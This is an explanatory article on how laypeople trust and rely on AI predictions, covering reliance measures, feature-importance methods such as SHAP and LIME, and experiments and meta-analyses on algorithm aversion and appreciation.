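# Trust in AI predictions and laypeople's judgments of feature importance

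## What trusting too much, trusting too little and feature importance mean

A prediction model uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown. For example, the owner of a flat tells a property website the flat's floor area, number of rooms and distance from the city centre, and whether the kitchen is new, and the website returns a likely rent of €1,150 a month. Each of these inputs is a feature. The model is the rule that turns the features into a rent, and a programmer obtained it by fitting a formula to thousands of flats with known rents. Other models return a category instead of a number, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or default, or whether a hotel review is genuine or fake.

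Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study what people do with such predictions. The owner may accept €1,150, move her own guess towards it or ignore it, and any of these can turn out badly because both she and the website are sometimes wrong. Related research examines which features laypeople, meaning people without professional training in the task or in machine learning, believe matter for rents, and which they believe affect the website's figure. Knowing which features the website uses can help an owner decide when to trust it. If she knows that it has no data on views, she has a good reason to doubt its figure for a flat that overlooks the sea, but no such reason for an ordinary flat.

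Researchers in this field use the word AI for very different programs, such as a small statistical classifier of hotel reviews in one experiment and the language model GPT-5.1 in another.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief or attitude that she can depend on an AI's output. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether she follows the output, adjusts towards it or rejects it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly distinguishes a willingness to be vulnerable to another party from acting on that party's advice.

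Trust and reliance do not always go together. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still her best option. Somebody can also trust an adviser in general but turn down a particular piece of advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgment also affect what people do.

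Some researchers count following advice as a form of trust, so a headline about "trust in AI" may be based on a questionnaire or on a record of people's choices. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and warned against mixing the two measures. People can report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them, and that rating doesn't show whether they follow its advice when they should.

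### Four outcomes and two errors

A person who must accept or reject a yes-or-no prediction can make two mistakes. Following a wrong prediction is over-reliance, which is how trusting too much appears in behaviour. Rejecting a right one is under-reliance, which is how trusting too little appears. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it, and "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human judgment even where an algorithm is at least as good.

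Appropriate reliance means following right predictions and rejecting wrong ones, as far as the available information allows. Some errors can't be detected from that information. If the website underestimates the rent of every flat near a tram line that opened last month, a neighbour can spot the pattern and correct for it. But if it gets a rent wrong because one landlord was in a hurry to let, nobody could have known from the features. Schemmer and colleagues call the first kind of error systematic and the second random. When all of an AI's errors are random, a person does best by always following it if it is more accurate than she is, and never following it if it is less accurate. If she always follows it, she will follow some wrong predictions, but not because she judged badly.

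### Measuring how far people move

For numerical predictions the usual measure is the weight of advice. The person writes down a first estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate. Then

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If her first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and her final estimate is 110, the weight is 10 / 40 = 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way toward the advice. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

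How far she should move depends on how good the advice is. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives 0.5 as a generally rational weight for advice that is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate, which makes sense if the two sources are about equally good. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a more general formula. If a person believes the AI's estimate is *r* times as precise as her own (precision is the inverse of the variance of the errors), the weight that fits her belief is *r* / (1 + *r*). The woman who moved a quarter of the way therefore behaved as though her first estimate were three times as precise as the AI's. If the AI were nine times as precise as she is, the right weight would be 0.9.

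People who receive advice usually move their own estimate less than halfway towards it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

A mean weight of 0.3 can come from a group in which everyone moves 30% of the way to the advice, or from one in which three people in ten adopt the advice outright and seven ignore it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* attributes this observation to Soll and Larrick. The mean also depends on whether it includes people who do not move at all. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, the mean weight was 0.51 among participants who revised their choice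 and 0.41 when the 77 who had not were included as zeros. The weight is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 100, advice of 101 and a final estimate of 105, the weight is 5. With advice of exactly 100, it is undefined because the denominator is zero.

A more basic limit is that the measure cannot show whether reliance was appropriate, because its formula leaves out the true answer. The woman who moved from 100 to 110 has a weight of 0.25 whatever the truth is. If it is 145, she made too little use of good advice, and if it is 95, she should not have moved up at all. The measure does work well for comparing how people treat the same advice under two labels. Researchers use it this way to look for algorithm appreciation, which means giving more weight to advice that supposedly comes from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

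### Switching and holding firm

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that account for whether answers are correct. The researchers also ask for an answer before and after the advice, but keep only the cases in which the AI contradicts the person's first answer and one of the two is right.

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases with a wrong first answer and right advice, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
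- Relative self-reliance: of the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice, the share in which the person holds firm.

Both shares run from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect discernment would score 1 on each. Subtracting the first share from 1 gives a rate of under-reliance, and subtracting the second from 1 gives a rate of over-reliance.

Cases where the person's initial judgment matched the AI's are left out because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI. Someone who already thought a review was fake before the AI called it fake may have ignored the AI entirely.

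Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without any explanation switched to right advice in 29.6% of the relevant cases and held firm against wrong advice in 71.9%. They therefore gave in to wrong advice in 28.1% of cases, almost the same rate at which they switched to right advice. They seem to have been slow to change their minds in general, with little regard to whether the AI was right, although the researchers read the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The task was also very hard for them, as their unaided accuracy was 55.5% and guessing would give 50%.

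These measures require people to give a first answer before they see the AI's advice. Outside the laboratory, people often see the AI's output before they have formed a view, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a person who has committed to an answer may cling to it. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore find more under-reliance than the same people would show at work. Most of the evidence still comes from such experiments. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure and four showed the advice from the start (some did both).

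### What an agreement rate can hide

Without a first answer, a researcher can still record how often the final answer matches the AI's. Comparing this agreement rate with the AI's accuracy can be misleading. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people agree with it about 70% of the time, their reliance may look well calibrated, or in line with the AI's accuracy, without being so.

In an invented example, an AI is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and people follow 80% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. The AI is then replaced with one that is right in 95 cases, but people still follow right and wrong predictions at the same rates.

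| | AI right in 70 of 100 | AI right in 95 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right prediction, followed | 56 | 76 |
| Right prediction, rejected (under-reliance) | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong prediction, followed (over-reliance) | 18 | 3 |
| Wrong prediction, rejected | 12 | 2 |
| Agreement with the AI | 74 | 79 |
| Right final answers | 68 | 78 |

People agree with the weaker AI in 74 cases, close to the 70 it gets right, but they still make 32 errors, 18 of over-reliance and 14 of under-reliance. These errors nearly cancel out in the agreement rate, because over-reliance raises it and under-reliance lowers it, but both kinds make the results worse.

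Schoeffer and colleagues worked out how loose the connection is. When an AI is 70% accurate and people agree with it 70% of the time, their final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%. It is 100% if they reject exactly the wrong predictions, and 40% if every prediction they reject is a right one. People who cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones have an expected accuracy of

agreement × AI accuracy + (1 − agreement) × (1 − AI accuracy)

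which here comes to 58%. The same formula gives about 60% for an agreement rate of 74%. The people in the table get 68 cases right, so they do have some ability to spot errors, though too little to beat the AI's own 70.

With the better AI, under-reliance becomes the more common error, with 19 cases against 3 of over-reliance. This is because there are more right predictions to reject and fewer wrong ones to follow, not because people have become more suspicious. At these rates, the two errors are equally common when the AI is right in 75% of cases, and under-reliance is more common above that. People also get fewer cases right than the AI would alone, 78 compared with 95. To beat it, they would need to agree with it in more than 90 cases.

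People's behaviour changes as an AI improves. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people soon over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-rely on automation that often fails, so we cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which error is more common in practice. But the number of errors does depend on the AI's accuracy as well as the person's judgment. This matters for reading experiments, because experimenters often choose the accuracy. The hotel-review classifier that Schemmer and colleagues built was right 86% of the time, but they picked the reviews so that it was right in only half of the cases participants saw. This is a sensible way to collect enough wrong predictions to study, but it makes the raw number of over-reliance errors a poor guide to what would happen with the classifier in ordinary use.

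Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, report figures similar to the invented ones. Their 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore agreed with the AI in 69.5% of trials, which is close to its accuracy, but gave the right answer in 63.9%. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 75%.

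### Separating the wrong rate from the wrong cases

In the left-hand column of the table, people got 68 cases right where the AI alone would have got 70, so they would have done better to follow it every time. This looks like under-reliance, even though their most frequent error was over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same contradiction in published experiments, and they trace it to a definition of appropriate reliance that judges each choice by its outcome.

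Their alternative is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They look at the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the share of those cases in which she goes with the AI. They then calculate three scores to set beside her actual one:

- The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI and always following oneself.
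- The benchmark is the expected score of an ideal chooser who judges correctly, from everything visible in each case, whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right.
- The constrained benchmark is the expected score of the same ideal chooser when she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that combining person and AI could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

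reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose an owner and the website disagree about whether the rent is fair on 100 flats. Fifty are ordinary, and the website is right on 40 of them and the owner on 10. The other 50 are odd in some way, such as having a sea view, and the website is right on 20 of them and the owner on 30. Always following the website gives 60 right answers, which is the baseline. An ideal chooser follows the website on the ordinary flats and the owner on the odd ones, and gets 70 right.

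Suppose the owner follows the website for 60 flats, 30 of each kind, because she cannot tell when it is likely to fail. She can expect 52 right answers. An ideal chooser who also had to follow it 60 times would pick all 50 ordinary flats and 10 of the odd ones, and could expect 68. Of the owner's 18 lost answers, 2 come from following the website too often and 16 from following it for the wrong flats. In the units of Guo and colleagues, the reliance loss is 0.2 and the discrimination loss is 1.6.

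What would help her depends on which mistake she makes. If she follows the website too often or too rarely overall, she needs to know how accurate it is on average. If she follows it for the wrong flats, she needs to learn where it fails. Guo and colleagues concede that a remedy for one problem will usually affect the other.

They reanalysed three earlier experiments this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected over-reliance when explanations brought no improvement. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal chooser would have, but this did them very little harm. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. In the hotel-review experiment of Lai and Tan (2019), the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser would have gained hardly anything over always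 following it. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss than people who saw the AI's answer from the start.

The method covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, and leaves out the compromises that the weight of advice measures. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written reviews. For their main results, Guo and colleagues scored the ideal chooser on the same data they had let the chooser learn from. This gives the chooser something close to hindsight, which inflates the discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious approximation, but the exact size of that loss is less certain than its rank.

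### Four meanings of importance

An owner who wants to know where the website fails will eventually ask which features matter, and that question has at least four answers.

Stated importance is how much a person says a feature matters, as a rating or a rank. Used weight is how much the feature affects the person's own judgments. A researcher infers it by asking the person to estimate the rents of many flats and working out which features the estimates follow. Model importance is how much the feature affects a particular model's predictions. Predictive value is how much the feature helps to predict the true outcome in the data, regardless of who or what makes the prediction.

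All four can differ in a single small case. Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that location matters most for rents. Her own estimates, however, jump whenever the listing mentions a new kitchen. The website's figure depends mainly on the number of rooms, because its makers fitted the model to old listings that often left out the floor area. And in a complete set of recent rents, floor area turns out to be the best predictor. The ranks might look like this, with 1 for the most important feature:

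| Feature | Stated importance | Used weight | Model importance | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| New kitchen | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Number of rooms | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Floor area | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Whether this woman "knows which features matter" depends on which two columns a researcher compares. Comparing her stated importance with her used weight tests her insight into herself. Comparing it with model importance tests her understanding of the website, and comparing it with predictive value tests her understanding of the housing market. She could be an excellent judge of the market and still have a poor idea of what the website does, especially if the website is a poor model. She could also misunderstand the market but rank the features exactly as a bad model does.

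### How analysts compute model importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. To calculate it for floor area, an analyst takes a set of flats with known rents and shuffles the floor areas among them, keeping each flat's other features the same. Then she runs the unchanged model again. If its typical error rises from €60 to €140, the permutation importance of floor area is €80. If the error stays at €60, the model does not need floor area for its accuracy. The result is global, meaning that it describes the model's behaviour over the whole set of flats and may not show how much floor area matters to the prediction for any one flat.

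Local attributions divide a single prediction among the input's features. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, such as a hotel review with a few words missing, and records what the model predicts for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those predictions, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the attributions. Schemmer and colleagues used LIME to highlight the words that pushed their classifier towards "genuine" or "fake".

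SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit. It starts from the model's average prediction, adds the features one at a time, and credits each with the change it makes to the prediction, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose the average rent prediction is €900, and for one flat the prediction is €1,100 given only its floor area, €1,050 given only its number of rooms and €1,150 given both. Floor area adds €200 if it comes first and €100 if it comes second, so its share is €150. The number of rooms adds €150 if it comes first and €50 if it comes second, so its share is €100. The shares add up to €250, the difference between this flat's predicted rent and the average prediction.

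These calculations are less exact than they look when features go together, as rooms and floor area do. Suppose every flat in a town has exactly 25 square metres per room. One website predicts the rent as €300 plus €12 per square metre, and another as €300 plus €300 per room. Their predictions are identical for every flat, so they are equally accurate. But shuffling the floor areas makes the first website's predictions much worse and doesn't change the second's. A formula of €300 plus €6 per square metre and €150 per room would also give the same rents, with the importance split between the two features. Nobody can tell from the data which formula is right, so there is no single fact about how important floor area "really" is.

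Real features overlap less neatly, which causes further problems. If the analyst shuffles floor area, she ends up testing the model on flats that do not exist, such as five rooms in 25 square metres. If she instead removes floor area and fits a new model, the number of rooms would fill most of the gap, and floor area would look unimportant. Rooms would look unimportant by the same test, although a model without either feature would predict very badly. SHAP needs a rule for what an absent feature means, and there are two defensible rules, which give the scores different meanings. If the analyst fills the gap with floor areas from the whole town, a feature that the model never uses gets no credit. If she uses only floor areas that fit the flat's number of rooms, an unused feature can get credit for what it reveals about a used one.

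Different methods can therefore produce different explanations of the same prediction, and Mishra and colleagues note that in practice they often do. In a study that compares laypeople's ratings with "the" importance of a feature in a model, the choice of method can determine whose ratings count as correct. A participant who ranks rooms first agrees with one of the two websites in the imaginary town and disagrees with the other, even though the websites make identical predictions.

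Guo and colleagues raise a separate doubt about whether LIME and SHAP help people decide how much to rely on a prediction. Both methods describe how the model gets from features to prediction, but not how often predictions of that kind are correct. The owner may learn that floor area added €150 to the website's figure, but she needs some knowledge of rents herself to judge from this whether €1,150 is a good estimate.

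## Experiments comparing advice from AI with advice from people

Psychologists use two main designs to test whether people treat advice from an AI differently from advice from a person. In a label experiment, everyone receives the same advice, but the experimenter tells some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. Only the label differs, so if one group moves further towards the advice, the label must be the cause. In a choice experiment, participants choose between a human forecaster and a statistical model, and earn more if the one they pick is accurate. The experimenter knows which forecaster is better on average, so she can tell whether participants picked the worse one.

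The best-known choice experiments, published in 2015, suggested that people avoid algorithms. The best-known label experiments, published in 2019, seemed to contradict this, suggesting that people favour algorithms.

### Choosing between a person and a model

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five choice experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In three of them, participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well past students had done compared with their classmates, using application data such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. In the other two, participants predicted a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as its population and number of major airports. For each task the researchers had a statistical model that used the same information.

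The first experiment randomly assigned 361 participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose to use either their own forecasts or the model's for all ten of the next students, and earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

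The model was the better choice for every group in every experiment. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about business students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. But people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen the model and the human forecast the same cases, 83% of whom had seen the model do better. Seeing the human's mistakes, which were usually larger, did not significantly reduce the number who chose the human.

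The correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model, calculated from the published test statistics, was 0.38 in the first experiment, 0.23 in the other admissions experiment that made this comparison, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline experiments. The effect was weakest where the model's advantage was largest, though the airline experiments also used online workers instead of visitors to a university laboratory.

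Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 among people who had not seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged between 2.5 and 2.7 in all four groups. People who had seen the model perform therefore had about equal confidence in it and in themselves, and most chose to rely on their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that most people choose a model only if they have more confidence in it than in the human.

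Attachment to one's own forecasts can't fully explain people's reluctance to bet on the model. In the fifth experiment, the human forecaster was a stranger who had taken part earlier, and seeing the model's mistakes still made participants less willing to bet on it. Overall, though, they were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than participants in the first experiment were to bet on it against themselves.

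These experiments give unusually clear evidence of under-reliance, because the researchers knew the true outcomes and the model was the better choice for every participant. But participants chose one forecaster for a whole series of cases, or for a single case they had not yet seen, so their choices don't show whether they could have spotted the forecasts that the model got wrong.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

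Even a good model makes errors when the outcome is hard to predict, so people who abandon every model they see err will abandon nearly all of them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted how high-school students had scored on a standardised maths test. The researchers told all participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

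In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, 73% did. The second experiment, with 816 people, varied the amount of freedom:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
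|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles. People seem to have wanted some say in the result, but cared much less about how much. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts also made more accurate forecasts than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people who had adjusted the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to use an algorithm again.

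The researchers found the same preference for adjusting forecasts in a supplementary experiment where the forecasts came from another participant instead of a model, so the preference is not specific to algorithms. People may dislike committing to any adviser who is sure to be wrong sometimes.

### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) questioned the idea that people generally distrust algorithms, noting that people already relied widely on algorithmic advice in search engines, navigation and online shopping. In their experiments, participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph or a song's future place in the charts, then saw advice and could revise their estimate. Laypeople gave more weight to the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

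Participants' preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The preference was also weaker among professional forecasters, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

The same person can show algorithm appreciation in a label experiment and apparent algorithm aversion in a choice experiment. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.4 to an algorithm's estimate and 0.3 to a stranger's. The label experiment compares these two weights, so she shows appreciation. In the choice experiment, she has to bet entirely on the algorithm's estimate or her own. She bets on her own because she gives it the remaining 0.6 of the weight when she combines it with the algorithm's. This looks like aversion, although her opinion of the algorithm hasn't changed.

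The experiments also differ in what participants knew about the algorithm's record. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues later pointed out that, in the 2015 choice experiments, most people who had no information about the model's performance chose the model. The two teams therefore agree that laypeople are often willing to use an algorithm they have never seen fail.

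### Preferences in 163 studies

By the early 2020s, psychologists had compared AI with people in many other situations, including job interviews, medical diagnosis, news writing and driving. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not seem to require personalization, meaning attention to what is particular about the individual.

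Most participants in the original studies had not answered comparable questions about these two conditions. The team therefore had coders rate how capable AI was at the task in each situation and how much personalization the task needed, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports 93 distinct situations. Tasks that met both conditions included predicting a product's sales and estimating a painting's period. AI recommends films well, but that task failed the personalization condition because people think recommendations should suit them personally. Running an experiment with human participants failed the capability condition.

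The researchers expressed preferences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average response to AI and the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation of responses. A positive *d* means people preferred AI. Where both conditions held, the average *d* was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In the other cases it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If responses follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.27 means a random person judging AI gives a more favourable response than a random person judging a human about 58% of the time. With a *d* of −0.50, this falls to about 36%.

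The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results into four groups and checks them in several ways. One check divides the situations at the median rating instead of the original cut-off, and another leaves out eight extreme results.

| Coders' rating of the situation | *d*, divided at the median | *d*, without extreme results |
|---|---|---|
| High AI capability, low need for personalization | 0.20 | 0.27 |
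| High AI capability, high need for personalization | −0.36 | −0.43 |
| Low AI capability, high need for personalization | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| Low AI capability, low need for personalization | −0.70 | −0.47 |

People preferred AI only in the first group, as the theory predicts. Where AI is capable, preference for it was much lower on tasks that need personalization, but there was no drop where AI isn't capable. This makes sense if people who already think AI is bad at a task need no further reason to reject it.

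The averages are less useful for predicting the result of a single study. With the extreme results excluded, the researchers would expect 80% of new effects in the first group to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so a study that met both conditions could still find a mild preference for humans.

The coders' ratings also leave some doubt about the explanation. They reflect how the coders saw each situation, but participants in the older studies, which go back to 2000, may have had a very different idea of what a computer could do. The situations also differed in many ways besides the two that the theory names. Qin and colleagues tested two other descriptions by asking 13 coders how analytical and how emotional each task was. No combination that included either rating significantly predicted a preference for AI. This gives some support to the original pair, but only an experiment that changes the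 need for personalization while keeping the task the same could show that this need causes the aversion.

### A small average aversion that varies widely

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results on consumers' responses to AI, from 76,142 participants. The average *d* was −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14, from the team's published output, *Descriptive Statistics*). This means that in a random pair of people, the one judging AI gave the more favourable response about 44% of the time. But a new effect could fall almost anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78, so the average doesn't reliably predict how people will respond to any particular AI, and the differences between studies are more informative.

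| What differed between studies | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Name for the AI | robot −0.83; algorithm −0.24; assistant −0.22; system −0.17 |
| Area of use | transport −0.80; law and public safety −0.45; social welfare −0.40; finance −0.26; healthcare −0.19; entertainment and lifestyle −0.18; operations and management −0.12 |
| AI's autonomy | extensive −0.28; limited −0.05 |
| Human in the comparison | expert −0.27; non-expert 0.01 |
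| AI's performance | inferior −0.53; equivalent −0.23; superior −0.11 |
| Period | before 2010 −0.33; 2010–2014 −0.47; 2015–2019 −0.42; from 2020 −0.12 |

Whether the human adviser is an expert matters a great deal for the dispute between aversion and appreciation. About four-fifths of the results compared AI with an expert, such as a doctor or a financial adviser. When the human was not an expert, people on average preferred neither. Someone who prefers a doctor's opinion to a program's may be responding to the doctor's training, and might still prefer the program to a neighbour.

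People responded less favourably to AI even when it performed as well as the human, which fits the usual definition of algorithm aversion. When it performed better, the remaining difference of −0.11 was too small to distinguish from zero. The result for autonomy resembles what Dietvorst and colleagues found when they let people adjust forecasts. *Not all AI is created equal*, an article on the research published by Valenzuela's business school, Esade, advises designers to let users override the AI or opt out.

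Each row of the table shows one difference without accounting for the others. Aversion may have fallen after 2020 because people grew used to AI, or because researchers began to study other tasks or compare AI with other kinds of people. Some of the averages are based on few results, with only 13 for robots and seven for transport. The latest studies in the collection are from 2023, so they can't show how people respond to the AI systems of 2026.

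The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to robots than to algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people were by far the most averse to robots. The second meta-analysis included few robot results, so the conflict may come from which studies each team included. Neither result reliably shows how a robot's body changes people's willingness to take its advice.

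### Attitudes, behaviour and study design

Many of the original studies did not measure whether people followed advice. Some asked job applicants whether an automated interview was fair, and others asked readers whether a computer-written article was credible. Qin and colleagues classified each result as an attitude or a behaviour, and found more appreciation of AI in attitudes than in behaviour. MIT Sloan's press release about the research, *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), lists this difference among the main influences on people's preferences.

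Zehnle and colleagues instead separated what people thought of AI, such as whether it was competent, from how they felt about it and how they behaved. The average *d* was −0.11 for thoughts, −0.31 for feelings and −0.22 for behaviour. The simpler classification counts both thoughts and feelings as attitudes, so whether attitudes appear more averse than behaviour depends on which attitudes the researchers measured. In studies from 2020 onwards, the aversion in people's thoughts had disappeared, with an average of 0.02, but the averages for feelings and behaviour were still −0.17 and −0.19. People may have come to see AI as competent without becoming equally comfortable with using it.

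Both teams found that participants were less favourable to AI when they judged both an AI and a human. In the second collection, the average was −0.38 in these studies and −0.19 in studies where each participant judged only one. Comparing the AI with a human may remind people of what the AI lacks. But Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, whether they saw the two kinds of advice together or separately, so a direct comparison does not always produce aversion.

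Zehnle and colleagues go further and describe resistance to AI as often an artefact of how researchers study it. They report that effects shrink as experiments become more realistic. Their output gives this only weak support when it takes each sign of realism separately:

| Feature of the study | *d* with the feature | *d* without it |
|---|---|---|
| Real behaviour as the outcome | −0.14 | −0.23 |
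| Pay that depends on the response | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Field setting | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Images, sound or other rich material | −0.26 | −0.20 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the last two are in the opposite direction from the one claimed. Only 21 of the 440 results came from field studies, so a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. There is stronger evidence that aversion to AI is greater when a study compares AI with an expert, or asks the same person to judge both AI and human advice, than when it uses the alternative designs.

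### Advice on a pension portfolio

A more recent experiment, reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how far AI advice changes a financial decision. 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products. They then saw a recommendation from "an AI system" and could change their choices. Their bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

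The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o the same product information and obtained a recommended portfolio from each. GPT-4 Turbo's was aggressive, with 30% in one very risky product. GPT-4o's was more cautious and spread the money over more products. Each participant saw one of the two at random. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups' final portfolios, and they calculated that 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's choices (confidence interval 30% to 43%).

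After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved it in the recommended direction. Adding a short explanation made no reliable difference to how much the advice influenced their portfolios.

Some participants (27%) believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. Those who held this belief mistakenly changed their portfolios as much as others did, but less in the direction the AI recommended. Because they were asked after deciding, the belief may have been a justification for their choice rather than its cause.

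The experiment shows that moving less than halfway toward the advice can still have large consequences. The aggressive recommendation had an expected annual return 3.12 percentage points higher than the cautious one, and a volatility 6.26 points higher. Participants took on more than a quarter of such differences just because they were randomly assigned one model's answer. Their return for the risk they took did not detectably improve. The experiment had no group that received the same advice from a human, so it can't show algorithm aversion or appreciation. It also can't identify who relied on the advice too much or too little, because the right amount of risk depends on the person.

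Both models were among the best available when the experiment took place in spring 2024, and are now well out of date. But participants did not know which model had advised them, so the age of the results matters mainly because people's general opinion of AI may have changed since.

### Whether aversion means under-reliance

Findings of algorithm aversion or appreciation show whether people favor advice from AI or from other people. They don't show whether people use AI too little or too much, because the right amount of reliance depends on how good the advice is.

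An owner who wants to know the rent for her flat gives a letting agent's estimate a weight of 0.5 and a website's a weight of 0.4, so she prefers the human advice. If the website's estimate is only a third as precise as her own, it should get a weight of 0.25, and she is still relying on it too much. Her neighbour gives a different website a weight of 0.5 and the agent only 0.3. If that website's estimate is nine times as precise as the neighbour's own, it should get a weight of 0.9, so the neighbour relies on it too little despite preferring the algorithm's advice to the agent's.

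A low weight for AI advice may also have nothing to do with AI, because people usually move less than halfway towards any advice. The pension savers' average weight of 0.41 is close to the 0.37 for neutrally described advisers in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, by Bailey and colleagues. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but the savers seem to have been about as cautious as people usually are with advice.

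The general habit of discounting advice can itself produce either error. The pension researchers cite work by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), who found that people combine their own forecast with an algorithm's using a weight that depends only weakly on which of the two is more informative. Suppose the owner always gives a website's estimate a weight of 0.4. Her own estimates have a typical error of €100, and her errors and the website's are independent and average out to zero. The results then depend on the website:

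| Website's typical error | Right weight | Her final error at a weight of 0.4 | Her final error at the right weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| €33 | 0.9 | €61 | €32 |
| €100 | 0.5 | €72 | €71 |
| €300 | 0.1 | €134 | €95 |

She relies too little on the best website, so her error is almost twice what it could have been. With the worst website, she relies on it too much and would have done better to ignore it. When the website is as accurate as she is, a weight of 0.4 keeps her error close to the lowest she could have had. Her attitude to websites is the same in all three rows, so a questionnaire about that attitude couldn't show whether she relies on a website too much or too little.

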